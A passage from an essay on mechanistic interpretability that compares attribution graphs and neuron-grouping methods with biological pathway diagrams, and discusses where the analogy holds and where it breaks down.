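Arora and colleagues state their rule for grouping neurons as a formula, the harmonic mean of two similarity scores. The result is low if either score is low, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same words but do different things therefore tend to end up in different groups.

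A declared rule lets another researcher reproduce the supernodes, but it doesn't show that the model's parts really fall into those groups. Arora and colleagues measured how distinct their groups were on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that a typical neuron fits its own group no better than the nearest other one. They got 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64.

### Where the analogy breaks down

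The review by Lindsey and colleagues reasonably supports the comparison with biology on the grounds that biologists have found models at several levels of detail useful for different purposes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare the field with neuroscience and find that researchers in both have trouble inferring mechanisms from observations. The more cautious *A Path Already Walked* rejects a loose comparison with brains and points out that language models are engineered, work in discrete steps and are fully observable.

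Full access to a network's internals should make some problems with biological pathway maps easier to solve in neural network diagrams. A gap on a pathway map may mean that nobody looked for a connection there. In an attribution graph, software could record whether an edge is missing because it fell below the pruning threshold or because a feature was inactive. But access to every number doesn't guarantee an explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a garbled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what led the model to refuse.

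Pathway maps usually show proteins that an inhibitor has switched off, but attribution graphs include only active features by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress a group of "can't answer" features, which are missing from the graph when the suppression succeeds. Ameisen and colleagues found these missing features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

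SBGN's rule that line thickness and position carry no meaning seems unsuitable for circuits. Circuit edges have signed values, which thickness and colour can show. Layers and tokens also have a natural order, so position can show where in the model and the text something happens.

Feedback also differs, because one pass through a language model has no cycles, so its circuits can't oscillate or act as toggles within that pass. However, each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass. To draw this feedback, researchers would have to join several attribution graphs, with the output node of one becoming a token node in the next. The review lists graphs of long texts as an open problem.

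A pattern of arrows may not mean the same thing in a neural network diagram as in a biological one. Kenney's post suggests that feedforward loops in language models may resemble those that help bacteria ignore brief signals. But that filtering depends on how long a signal lasts, and a feature has no duration within a single forward pass. The arrows alone also don't show whether the target feature needs input from both the direct and indirect routes to activate, which depends on the routes' weights and the feature's threshold.
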